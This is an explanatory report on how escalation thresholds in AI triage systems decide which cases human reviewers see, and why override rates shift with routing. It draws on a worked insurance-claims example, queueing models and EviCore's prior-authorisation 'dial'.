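# AI Triage and Human Review: How Escalation Thresholds Change Override Rates

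## How AI systems choose which decisions people review

In AI triage, software decides most cases alone and passes the rest to a human reviewer, who can confirm or replace the proposed decision. Banks use it to sort card payments, online platforms to sort posts, and hospitals to sort scans. Engineers often call this a human-in-the-loop system. An override is a reviewer's decision that replaces one the AI made or proposed. Organisations count overrides to judge how well the software decides or how closely people check it, but the count also depends on which cases reach a reviewer.

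### From score to queue

Suppose a customer sends a travel insurer a claim for lost luggage. Software reads the form, the receipts and the policy, proposes a refusal, and estimates a 10% probability that refusing is the wrong decision. The insurer has already set an escalation threshold, which is the probability of error at which a case goes to a person. With a threshold of 5%, the claim joins a queue for an employee to review, but with a threshold of 20%, the refusal letter goes out within the minute without anyone reading the file, making the refusal an unreviewed decision. The review share is the fraction of all cases that a person reviews.

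Some systems score risk, as this one does, and others score confidence. Raising the threshold sends fewer cases to people if the score measures risk, but more if it measures confidence. This report therefore uses "widening review" to mean moving the threshold in whichever direction sends more cases to people, and "narrowing review" to mean moving it in the other direction.

The score is an estimate and may be inaccurate. Statisticians call scores calibrated when they match actual error rates. For example, about ten of every hundred decisions with a calibrated error score of 10% are wrong. Much of the theory below assumes the scores are calibrated.

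### Three routing designs

One design sends people the cases the AI is unsure of. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes this design using two thresholds. The software estimates the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. It answers no below the lower threshold and yes above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. If the software always picks the likelier answer, its chance of being wrong is the probability of the other answer, which is highest at 50%. An organisation that wants as many correct decisions as possible from a fixed number of reviews should therefore review the cases nearest 50%. Muric and Minton assume that the probabilities are calibrated and that reviewers never err, and the range sent to reviewers can shift away from being centred on 50% if the goal is something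 other than accuracy.

Many classifiers produce scores bunched near 0 and near 1, with few in the middle. Small threshold changes of the same size can therefore add a few cases to the review queue or many, depending on how many cases have scores between the old threshold and the new one.

A second design sends people only the cases where the software proposes an adverse outcome. The luggage insurer might let software pay claims alone but require an employee to review every proposed refusal. This design is attractive because a wrong refusal hurts a customer, while a wrong payment costs the insurer money. But reviewers can then catch only wrong refusals. Claims that the software wrongly paid remain among the final errors, the wrong decisions left after human review, without being counted as overrides. The cut-off between paying and refusing is also the escalation threshold, so fewer cases reach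 a person if the insurer sets the software to pay more claims.

The third design ranks cases by risk and sends the riskiest ones to reviewers, up to a fixed number. Suppose a fraud team can examine 200 payments a day. If the software flags 1,000 payments, the team sees the riskiest fifth, but if it flags 4,000, the team sees only the riskiest twentieth. A payment that would be reviewed on the first day could go through unreviewed on the second. The threshold is the risk level of the 200th payment, so it can change from day to day without anyone deciding to change it.

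Real systems mix these designs. Muric and Minton's method combines uncertainty with a budget by searching for the pair of thresholds that performs best without exceeding a set number of expected reviews. Repeating the search for different budgets shows a manager how much an extra reviewer would improve performance.

### Two override rates

Suppose software handles 1,000 cases, people review 100 of them, and they override 8. The override rate per reviewed case is 8 out of 100, or 8%. The override rate per decision is 8 out of 1,000, or 0.8%, which equals the rate per reviewed case multiplied by the review share. Moving the threshold alone can change both rates, because it changes the number of cases in the queue and their case mix, meaning how the queue is divided by difficulty or risk.

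Organisations track override rates for two conflicting reasons. The older one is that overrides can be a symptom of bad software. In its guidance on statistical models, the OCC (2011), which regulates US national banks, told banks to track overrides and the reasons for them, and said that a high rate is often a sign that a model needs revision or redevelopment. In April 2026, the US bank regulators jointly replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance no longer mentions overrides in its passage on ongoing monitoring, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents from its scope.

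The other reason is that a lack of overrides can be a sign of bad reviewing. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they assessed the case, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In its audit toolkit (*Human review*), the ICO asks organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The Dutch data protection regulator recommended counting rejected outcomes as a simple starting point, as PPC Land reported in *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software written and tested by AI, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing".

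That paper proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, which is better than reading the override rate alone. However, the error rate should be measured on the cases in the queue. If the queue has been filled with the hardest cases, the error rate over all cases is a poor guide to how often people should override the machine. A high override rate is also inconclusive. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent correction is not necessarily good oversight and recommends reading the numbers together with a close look at individual cases.

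Override rates also depend on what counts as an override. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents, gives the example of a reviewer who keeps an agent's coverage decision on an insurance claim but rewrites the explanation. The protocol logs this as an override, with a tag showing that the decision was kept. Many such edits around one policy clause suggest a poor template or weak document retrieval, whereas many reversals suggest that the agent is getting the clause wrong. An organisation that counts both as overrides will report a higher rate than one that counts only reversals.

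### Setting the threshold by cost

The usual starting point for choosing a threshold is Chow's rule, named after the IBM researcher C. K. Chow. Chow credited the rule to a 1957 paper, but Chow's 1970 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, gave it its standard form. The 1970 paper dealt with machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could name a character or reject it, and rejected characters were rescanned or inspected by hand.

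Chow's rule rejects a character when the probability that the machine's best guess is wrong exceeds a threshold. The losses assigned to a rejection, an error and a correct reading determine that threshold.

t = (cost of rejection − cost of correct reading) ÷ (cost of error − cost of correct reading)

If a correct reading carries no loss, t is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. Chow also showed that t is the rate at which errors fall as slightly more cases are sent to review. With t at 5%, reviewing another hundred cases removes about five errors, and the system had already read the other ninety-five correctly.

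The rule charges a fixed price for handing a case over and does not ask whether the person then gets it right. For human review that omission matters, so the calculation needs one more term, the catch rate: the fraction of AI errors in the queue that reviewers correct. Review is then worth its price when

error probability × cost of an error × catch rate > cost of review

Suppose a wrong decision costs the luggage insurer $500, reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see, and a review costs $20. The cut-off is then 20 / (500 × 0.75), or a 5.3% chance of error. The luggage claim, with a 10% chance of error, goes to a reviewer because the review saves an expected $37.50 and costs $20. If a review costs $100 instead, the cut-off rises to 26.7% and the system issues the decision on the same claim without review.

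| Cost of an error | Catch rate | Cost of a review | Review when error probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 75% | $20 | 5.3% |
| $500 | 75% | $100 | 26.7% |
| $500 | 50% | $20 | 8.0% |
| $1,000 | 75% | $20 | 2.7% |

All four rows use the same AI. They differ only in the cost of labour, the skill of the reviewers or the cost of a mistake, yet the highest cut-off is ten times the lowest.

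The formula is a simplification in at least two ways. It ignores the harm a reviewer does by overturning a correct decision, and counting that harm would raise the cut-off. It also depends on accurate error probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which is seldom available in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. To fix this, they used several thresholds tied to the different classes of case.

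The other weakness is how the cost of review is modeled. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that researchers typically treat this cost as constant even though it may vary in practice. It varies by the hour in an office with a fixed number of reviewers.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, build a mathematical model around that variation. Their argument is that an organisation with a fixed team pays for each review partly in delay, because every case that joins the queue makes later cases wait longer. They call the resulting cost the shadow price of capacity: the extra future cost of making the queue one case longer. The best policy in the model sends a case to a person when

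expected cost of an AI error ≥ review fee + shadow price

Put the luggage claim through it. A 10% chance of a $500 error makes an expected cost of $50, since reviewers in this model catch everything. With a fee of $20, the claim deserves review as long as the added delay costs no more than $30. On a quiet morning the delay might cost $5, and a person reads the claim. By late afternoon it might cost $45, and the software refuses the claim alone. (These dollar figures are illustrative and do not come from the model.)

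The result depends on fairly strong assumptions. Cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each has a risk score that is available to the system immediately. A higher score always means a greater expected loss from error. Each additional waiting case adds at least as much loss as the one before it. The system always has access to the AI's current reliability. Reviewers make no errors and work at a constant pace without tiring.

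Under these conditions, the best risk threshold never falls as the backlog grows, so a longer queue either narrows the range of cases people review or leaves it unchanged. Wang and Rachev call this congestion shedding, and it fits older theory on when a busy service should turn customers away.

When an AI becomes less reliable, each unreviewed case becomes more dangerous, which is a reason to widen review. But reviewers can also expect many more cases, which raises the shadow price and is a reason to narrow review. Wang and Rachev prove that review should widen if the immediate rise in the cost of errors is at least as large as the rise in the shadow price. They assume that this is typical of fraud detection and healthcare, but do not derive it. They also prove that if the cases that safety requires a person to see arrive faster, on average, than the team can clear them, then under any threshold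 either the queue grows without end or some of those cases go unreviewed.

The numbers from the accompanying simulation of a content moderation team are much less trustworthy than the proofs. The moving threshold cut the average total cost to 26.05, from 58.37 under a single fixed threshold. A policy that watched the backlog but ignored changes in the AI's reliability reached 27.00, so nearly all of the reduction came from responding to the queue. But the fixed threshold seems a weak comparison. Under it, reviewers had an average of 0.22 cases waiting or in progress, which at the stated working speed means they saw fewer than 3 in every 100 cases. That does not fit the paper's claim that the fixed threshold caused massive queues. The stated capacity of 7.5 cases a minute is also inconsistent with five reviewers each handling 1.2 a minute, which makes 6. The conclusion about which direction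 the threshold should move still holds, but how much an organisation would gain by moving it is unknown.

### Who sets the threshold, who can see it, and who knows when it moves

These are separate questions, and in real cases the answers often name different people.

A risk committee or a software supplier may set the threshold, or nobody may be assigned to set it. When the number of reviews is fixed, whoever decides how many reviewers to hire effectively sets the threshold, and that person may never have seen a score.

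The escalation threshold can be hard to find out, even for the organisation that issues the decision. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance acknowledges that a bank that buys a model may not receive its code, data or methodology from the vendor. A customer whose claim the software refused usually knows even less, and may not know that a threshold exists.

For understanding override rates, it matters most to know when the threshold moves. Wang and Rachev advise managers to program the software to raise the threshold for review by a set step each time the backlog grows by a set number of cases, and to switch to lower thresholds as soon as a monitor detects that the AI is faltering. Such a threshold could move many times a day without anyone deciding to move it. The OCC's 2011 guidance called for every change to a model's code to be logged and open to audit, but these threshold changes leave the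 code unchanged. The override log that the ICO recommends would not show when the threshold moved either, unless each entry also recorded the threshold in force at the time.

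## A claims office with 100,000 claims: what a moved threshold does to the override rate

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a month. For each one, software proposes to pay or refuse and estimates the probability that its proposal is wrong. If that probability is above the escalation threshold, the claim goes to a human reviewer. The software settles the rest alone. The example and its figures are invented, but insurers are pursuing similar arrangements. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes property and casualty insurers that want simple claims to go through automatically while people closely watch complex or risky ones.

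### Five bands of claims

The claims fall into five bands according to how sure the software is.

| Band | Claims | AI error rate | AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (most confident) | 60,000 | 1% | 600 |
| B | 20,000 | 4% | 800 |
| C | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| D | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
| E (least confident) | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 |
| All | 100,000 | 5.2% | 5,200 |

The AI gets 94.8% of claims right. More than half of its errors are in bands D and E, which hold only a tenth of the claims. Reviewers catch 75% of the AI errors they see and, for now, never reverse a correct decision. Since each decision is either pay or refuse, reversing a wrong one corrects it.

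This AI is better than general-purpose language models have been at a similar task. *InsClaimBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, tested six models on 3,780 claim files covering motor, property and health insurance. The models got between 74% and 80% of the payout decisions right, so their error rates were at least as high as band D's. Four claims experts got 96.8% right on a sample of the same files. The example is still plausible, because the benchmark's builders changed selected facts in most of the files to flip a judgment, and an ordinary month at an insurer presumably contains many more routine claims.

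The 75% catch rate may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. A lower catch rate reduces both override rates in the same proportion. At 30%, an office reviewing bands C, D and E would have an override rate per reviewed case of 5.7% instead of 14.25%. As long as the catch rate stays constant, its level doesn't affect whether moving the threshold raises or lowers the override rates.

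### Four review policies

In the first case, the office reviews bands C, D and E. Its reviewers see 20,000 claims containing 3,800 AI errors, and they override 2,850 of those errors. The override rate is 14.25% of reviewed claims, or 2.85% of all 100,000 claims. After review, 2,350 errors remain, including 950 that reviewers missed and 1,400 in bands A and B, which nobody reviewed.

| Claims reviewed | Review share | Overrides | Override rate per reviewed case | Override rate per decision | Final errors |
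|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to E | 20% | 2,850 | 14.25% | 2.85% | 2,350 |
| E only | 4% | 1,200 | 30% | 1.2% | 4,000 |
| B to E | 40% | 3,450 | 8.6% | 3.45% | 1,750 |
| 20,000 random claims from A | 20% | 150 | 0.75% | 0.15% | 5,050 |

Now suppose the office loses most of its reviewers and reviews only E instead of C to E. The software makes the same 5,200 errors under both policies and the reviewers are equally careful, but customers now receive 4,000 wrong decisions instead of 2,350. The override rate per reviewed case more than doubles, while the rate per decision falls by more than half. A manager might conclude that the software had deteriorated from the first rate alone, or that it had improved from the second alone.

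Widening review to bands B through E has the opposite effect. Reviewers make 600 more corrections in total, outcomes improve, and the override rate per decision rises to 3.45%. The rate per reviewed case falls to 8.6% because most band B decisions are correct.

If the office reviewed 20,000 random claims from band A instead of the claims in bands C to E, the number of reviews would stay the same, but both override rates would fall to a nineteenth of their former level and final errors would more than double. The two rates fall by the same factor because the review share is fixed at 20%, so the rate per decision is always a fifth of the rate per reviewed case. Moving the threshold would not produce this queue. The office would have to replace the threshold with spot checks on routine claims, perhaps because those are quick to read. Because such a change leaves the number of reviews the same,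 an office cannot rule out a routing change by confirming that its reviewers are handling the usual number of claims.

Both teams of reviewers catch three errors in four, but their override rates differ because the AI's error rate is 19% in the queue for C to E and 1% in the sample from band A. Comparing both override rates with the AI's overall error rate of 5.2% is therefore misleading. The reviewers of C to E seem to override nearly three times as often as the AI errs, and the reviewers of the band A sample seem to accept almost everything with little scrutiny.

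### Why the two rates move in opposite directions

The pattern does not depend on these particular bands. The office ranks all claims from most to least doubtful and reviews from the top down to its threshold. If q is the review share, V is the override rate per decision and R is the override rate per reviewed case, then R = V/q. The marginal case is the next claim that would enter the queue if the office widened review very slightly, and o is the probability that a reviewer overrides it. In the claims office, o is the AI's error probability multiplied by the catch rate, or 3% for a claim in band B.

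Widening review by a small share of all claims, dq, adds o × dq overrides per decision. Therefore

dV/dq = o

The quotient rule applied to V/q then gives the change in the other rate:

dR/dq = (q × o − V) ÷ q² = (o − R) ÷ q

Sending more claims to review raises the override rate per decision, as long as reviewers override some of the added claims. The override rate per reviewed claim falls if reviewers override the added claims less often than those already in the queue, even if the added claims were well worth reviewing.

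At the threshold for reviewing C to E, the next claims come from band B, so o is 3% and R is 14.25%. With q at 0.2, the formula gives a slope of (0.03 − 0.1425) ÷ 0.2, or about −0.56. Adding another 1,000 claims raises q by 0.01, so it should lower R by about 0.56 percentage points and raise V by 0.03 points. Calculated exactly, R falls by 0.54 points to 13.71%, and V rises to 2.88%. The two results for R differ slightly because the slope is exact only for an infinitely small change in q.

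If the probability of an override declines all the way down the ranking, o is always below the average for the claims ranked higher, and the two rates always move in opposite directions. Where the probability is flat, R does not change. Every claim in band E has a 30% chance of an override, so an office that reviews only band E could halve its queue without changing its rate per reviewed case, but its rate per decision would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%.

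The difference between a marginal case and an average one can also distort a common test for racial bias in police searches, which compares how often searches of different groups turn up contraband. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagine officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. In one group each driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance, and in the other either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches then succeed 75% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, although the officers hold both groups to the same standard. Similarly, two claims offices with identical thresholds and equally good reviewers can report different override rates because one office's doubtful claims are more doubtful.

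Knowing both an insurer's review share and its override rate is still not enough to work out its threshold. In another of their constructed examples, officers search 64% of a group and find contraband in 44% of the searches. Those figures fit a threshold of either 35% or 25%, depending on how the probability of carrying contraband varies across drivers.

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer uses two error rates that parallel the two override rates but are measured on the cases the machine keeps. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "selective risk", the errors among accepted cases divided by accepted cases, from "generalized risk", the same errors divided by all cases. When the office reviews bands C to E, 1,400 of the 80,000 unreviewed decisions are wrong, so the selective risk is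 1.75% and the generalized risk, measured over all 100,000 claims, is 1.4%. Reviewing only band E raises the generalized risk by 2.2 points, to 3.6%. Reviewers would have caught three quarters of those additional errors, so the override rate per decision falls by 1.65 points.

If the AI is stable and reviewers never overturn a correct decision, the number of final errors is 5,200 minus the number of overrides. Each override lost by narrowing the queue therefore adds one final error. The equation does not hold under several of the complications below.

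### When the score does not track error

The two derivatives are simple arithmetic and hold for any ranking, however poor, as long as reviewers treat the existing queue as before. But R falls as review widens only if claims near the threshold are less likely to end in an override than the claims above it. If the office ranked its claims at random, that difference would disappear. Reviewers would override 3.9% of the claims they reviewed at any threshold, and only the rate per decision would change with the size of the queue.

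If a score sends the cases least likely to be overridden to review first, widening review raises both override rates. An office that reviewed band A and then added band B would see its rate per reviewed case rise from 0.75% to 1.3% and its rate per decision from 0.45% to 1.05%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) formally states the general point that a stricter confidence threshold can never increase the share of documents a machine accepts alone, but the error rate among the accepted documents can rise or fall unless confidence is related to loss. An organisation has to measure that relation on its own cases.

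The confidence that language models state as a number is often a poor guide to whether they are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify a teenage author's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the answer was wrong. Sending reviewers the low-confidence answers from such a model would catch no more errors than picking answers at random, and might catch fewer.

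Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested leading models on questions about images of charts and tables. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98 out of 100, but GPT-5.6-sol answered 97.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini 84.3%. A confidence threshold that suits one model may therefore not suit its replacement.

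Changing a model's instructions can change how many cases go to human review, even when the threshold stays the same. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions. Accuracy against human coders stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule to all eight versions that flagged any answer with an extracted probability below 0.99, and the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

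Under the default instructions, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers. When the instructions asked the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged answers were barely more accurate than the full set. Yorke warns that the procedure may have measured the probability before the final answer, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models more confident.

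Nobody reviewed the flagged answers, but arithmetic limits what the override rates could have been. Under the default instructions, reviewers who corrected every flagged error would have overridden about 20% of all decisions. With step-by-step reasoning, they could not have overridden more than 0.9%. A team that rewrote its prompt to improve its explanations might see overrides almost disappear, even though the model and nominal threshold stayed the same and accuracy barely changed.

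### When reviewers change with the queue

The claims office example also assumes that reviewers catch 75% of errors in any queue, but the catch rate probably depends on how common errors are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Miss rates fell and false alarms rose as cancerous cells became more common.

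AI errors play the part of the cancerous cells in a review queue. They make up 19% of the claims when the office reviews C to E, but only 11.5% when it reviews B to E. If reviewers become less alert as errors become rarer, widening review lowers the catch rate for every claim in the queue, including those that were there before. Writing k for the catch rate and e for the AI errors in the queue as a share of all claims, V = k × e, and the first derivative gains a second term:

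dV/dq = o + e × dk/dq

When wider review makes reviewers less alert, the new term is negative and can outweigh o. Suppose adding band B to the queue lowers the catch rate from 75% to 60%. Reviewers then override 2,760 claims, down from 2,850, despite reviewing twice as many. The override rate falls to 2.76% of all decisions and 6.9% of reviewed cases, while final errors rise from 2,350 to 2,440. If the catch rate falls below about 62%, the wider queue leaves more errors than the narrower one.

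The size of that drop is only illustrative, because the students were not checking a machine's proposals and the experimenters told them in advance how many cancerous cells to expect. Claims reviewers also have experience, feedback and a file to read. But the direction of the effect is well documented in radiology and airport baggage screening, so an office that doubles its queue should measure the catch rate again instead of reusing the old one.

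### Large changes in the rate with little change in outcomes

With the catch rate back at 75%, suppose the office still reviews bands C to E but adds 20,000 random claims from band A, perhaps because a new manager wants people to see more of the routine work. Reviewers then handle 40,000 claims and make 3,000 overrides. The override rate per reviewed claim falls by almost half, from 14.25% to 7.5%, while final errors fall only from 2,350 to 2,200.

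Each extra correction takes about 133 extra reviews, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what a review and an error cost. If the office had instead doubled its queue by adding the 20,000 claims in band B, it would have made one extra correction for every 33 extra reviews and left 1,750 final errors. The override rate per reviewed case would have been similar, at 8.6% instead of 7.5%, even though the office would have made 450 fewer wrong decisions.

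An outside observer could easily mistake the drop to 7.5% for better software, because a real improvement could produce nearly the same rate. If the AI's error rate halved in every band, an office reviewing C to E would override 7.1% of reviewed cases, and its wrong decisions would fall to 1,175, compared with 2,200 at the 7.5% rate. The override rate would also fall to 7.1% if reviewers caught half as many errors, but there would then be 3,775 wrong decisions.

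*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes an even starker case, in which industrial inspection software classifies surface defects in photographs and sends a prediction to a person when its confidence is below 0.90. In a test on 270 images, confidence was below that threshold for 237. The software made two errors, both among the 14 images with confidence below 0.60.

Suppose inspectors would correct both errors. The override rate per reviewed case is then 2 out of 237, or 0.8%, at a threshold of 0.90, and 2 out of 14, or 14.3%, at a threshold of 0.60. At both thresholds, the rate per decision is 0.7% and no final errors remain. Because o is zero for all 223 images between the thresholds, adding them to the queue lowers R without changing V. The developers did not systematically search for the best threshold, and they would be unwise to adopt 0.60 on this evidence, since two errors are weak evidence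 of where the next one will fall. But the test shows that the override rate per reviewed case can change seventeenfold while every product receives the same decision.

### When reviewers reverse correct decisions

So far every override has been a correction. Now suppose the reviewers also wrongly reverse 750 of the 9,000 correct decisions in band C, perhaps because these claims look suspicious but are in order. They still make no such mistakes in bands D and E.

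| Claims reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Override rate per reviewed case | Override rate per decision | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to E | 2,850 | 750 | 18% | 3.6% | 3,100 |
| D and E | 2,100 | 0 | 21% | 2.1% | 3,100 |

Dropping band C cuts the override rate per decision from 3.6% to 2.1% and removes 10,000 reviews. The number of wrong decisions stays the same, because reviewers in that band were correcting 750 errors and creating 750 others, but different customers receive them. Without review, 750 people keep the AI's correct decisions, and 750 others are left with errors that reviewers would have corrected. If the reviewers' mistaken reversals mostly granted payment and the missed errors were mostly refusals, customers would be worse off overall even though the number of wrong decisions was unchanged.

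The override probability o now has two parts. With p for the AI's error probability, k for the catch rate and w for the rate at which reviewers reverse correct decisions:

o = k × p + w × (1 − p)

Correcting the AI's errors and reversing its correct decisions both raise the override rate, but only the former reduces final errors, while the latter adds to them. Reviewing a band stops reducing errors overall once w, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse, reaches k × p ÷ (1 − p), where k is the share of errors they catch and p is the AI's error rate in that band. At a catch rate of 75%, the break-even value of w is 50% in band E, 18.8% in D, 8.3% in C, 3.1% in B and about 0.8% in A. A reviewer who wrongly reverses 2% of correct decisions would therefore reduce errors in band E but increase them in band A. Among 20,000 random claims from A, that reviewer would correct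 150 errors and create 396.

In *InsClaimBench*, experts who decided the sampled claims without seeing the answers were wrong about 3.2% of the time. At that rate, reviewers who ignored the AI's proposals would make roughly 640 errors in the 20,000 band A claims, where the AI makes 200. Band A claims are probably easier for people too, so the real number would be lower. Still, when the software's confidence is justified, higher confidence means fewer errors for a reviewer to correct.

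People do reverse correct machine judgments in experiments. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gave participants the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate at detecting deception. The participants were only 76% accurate, even though they had been told the model's accuracy and confidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of earlier research, concludes that people's judgments about when to depart from algorithmic advice are typically incorrect. For example, American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

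But the same 2021 review cites a child welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of its errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of AI in judicial decisions, reports a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release defendants facing violent charges, which suggests that they picked out relevant information that the others missed or misused. An average rate of wrong reversals can therefore hide whether individual reviewers help or do harm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends measuring how often reviewers change correct outputs separately from how often they accept wrong ones.

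When a reviewer sets an amount instead of choosing only between pay and refuse, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. With one form of AI help, 61% of participants adopted its suggestion when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time, so most of those rejections would count as overrides but leave the answer wrong. Insurers face the same problem with payouts. The models in *InsClaimBench* got both the decision and the amount right on only 48% to 73% of claims.

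### AI error and final error

Two measures of quality have been running side by side. The AI error rate is the share of the software's own proposals that are wrong, and it stays at 5.2% under every policy in the first comparison. The final error rate is the share of decisions that are still wrong when they reach the customer:

final errors = AI errors − errors corrected + correct decisions reversed

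Under the four policies in that comparison, the final error rate runs from 1.75% to 5.05%. An insurer can lower that rate by hiring reviewers, without improving its software, and can lose the benefit of better software by cutting review too far.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, build this distinction into a method for deciding when a company can put an AI agent to work. They calculate the reliability of the combined system as

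reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the AI completes alone, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate on the cases that go to people. When the claims office reviews C to E, that is 0.8 × 98.25% + 0.2 × 95.25%, or 97.65%. When it reviews only band E, it is 0.96 × 96.25% + 0.04 × 90%, or 96%.

The human term fell from 95.25% to 90% even though the reviewers were no less careful. Band E contains more errors, so a team that misses a quarter of them leaves more uncorrected. Chatrath and colleagues also caution that the success of human review may vary with the routing policy, because a more selective policy can send reviewers harder cases. A company that measured its reviewers on the old queue and assumed the same success rate on the new one would overestimate the new arrangement's reliability.

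They also show that two AIs with nearly equal accuracy can require very different amounts of human review. On a task auditing patient records, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a combined reliability of 76%, given an assumed success rate for reviewers, the GPT-5.4 system had to send 39.2% of cases to people and the Sonnet system 29.6%. The Sonnet system could send fewer cases because of differences in the AIs' stated confidence.

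Accuracy on unreviewed decisions is a third number, which organisations can confuse with the AI's overall accuracy. When the claims office reviews bands C to E, the software is right on 98.25% of the claims it settles alone. Widening review to include band B raises that to 99% because people take over more of the claims the software is more likely to get wrong, not because the software has improved. Yorke found the same effect with real outputs. Keeping only the questions on which all eight versions of the instructions produced the same answer raised the default version's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers.

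Some public programmes are already judged by the errors that remain after review. In the American food-benefit programme SNAP, auditors re-examine a random sample of cases each month, and the government calculates a payment error rate, which is the money overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated ways to lower that rate by checking cases before benefits are paid.

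In one approach, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and reviewers search the riskiest for mistakes. In another, AI flags specific discrepancies for reviewers to check. The simulation assumes that searching one part of a file corrects the errors there half the time, while checking a flagged error succeeds 80% of the time. In the simulation, under its main assumptions, ranking by risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining the ranking with AI flags. The flags cannot reveal income that an applicant never disclosed.

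The programme's measure also includes dollar amounts, while the claims office example counts a $50 mistake the same as a $50,000 one in both overrides and final errors. If the software were most confident about the largest claims, an insurer could correct most of its errors and still lose most of the money at stake in them.

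## EviCore and UnitedHealthcare: which treatment requests a clinician sees

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment the insurer would pay for, a practice called prior authorisation. Insurers use it to avoid paying for unnecessary or harmful care, but many doctors say it delays or blocks care their patients need. Prior authorisation was rare until the 1980s, and early estimates put denials at 1% to 2%. It has since become routine in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US government's Medicare insurance for people aged 65 and over. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Medicare Advantage insurers received more than 46 million requests in 2022 and denied about 7.4% of them in full or in part. Patients appealed fewer than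 a tenth of those denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the ones appealed.

Most requests end in approval, so insurers let software approve the easy ones immediately and send the rest to nurses and doctors. The luggage insurer similarly let software pay claims alone, but had an employee review every refusal the software proposed. Here, the software either approves a request or passes it on without proposing a refusal.

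### EviCore's dial

In October 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum published an investigation of EviCore, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna. More than 100 insurers hire EviCore to handle requests for specialised and expensive care, and their plans cover about 100 million people. A doctor's office enters details of the patient and the proposed treatment, and an algorithm scores the request. The algorithm can approve the request immediately. Otherwise, EviCore's nurses and doctors review it using the company's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

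Five former employees said that EviCore could change how many requests went to review, and some insiders called the algorithm "the dial" because the company could adjust it. The algorithm scores each request by its estimated chance of approval. Raising the cut-off for automatic approval sends more requests to clinicians. If the cut-off is 75%, the software approves a request that scores 80%, but if the cut-off is 95%, the same request goes to a clinician.

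Former employees gave several reasons why EviCore changed how many requests it sent to clinicians. One said Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to clinicians. Several said EviCore sometimes increased review without telling its clients, because it wasn't saving them enough to justify its contracts. When doctors or employers complained about rejections, EviCore could reduce review again. Under some contracts, the company kept part of what it saved the insurer.

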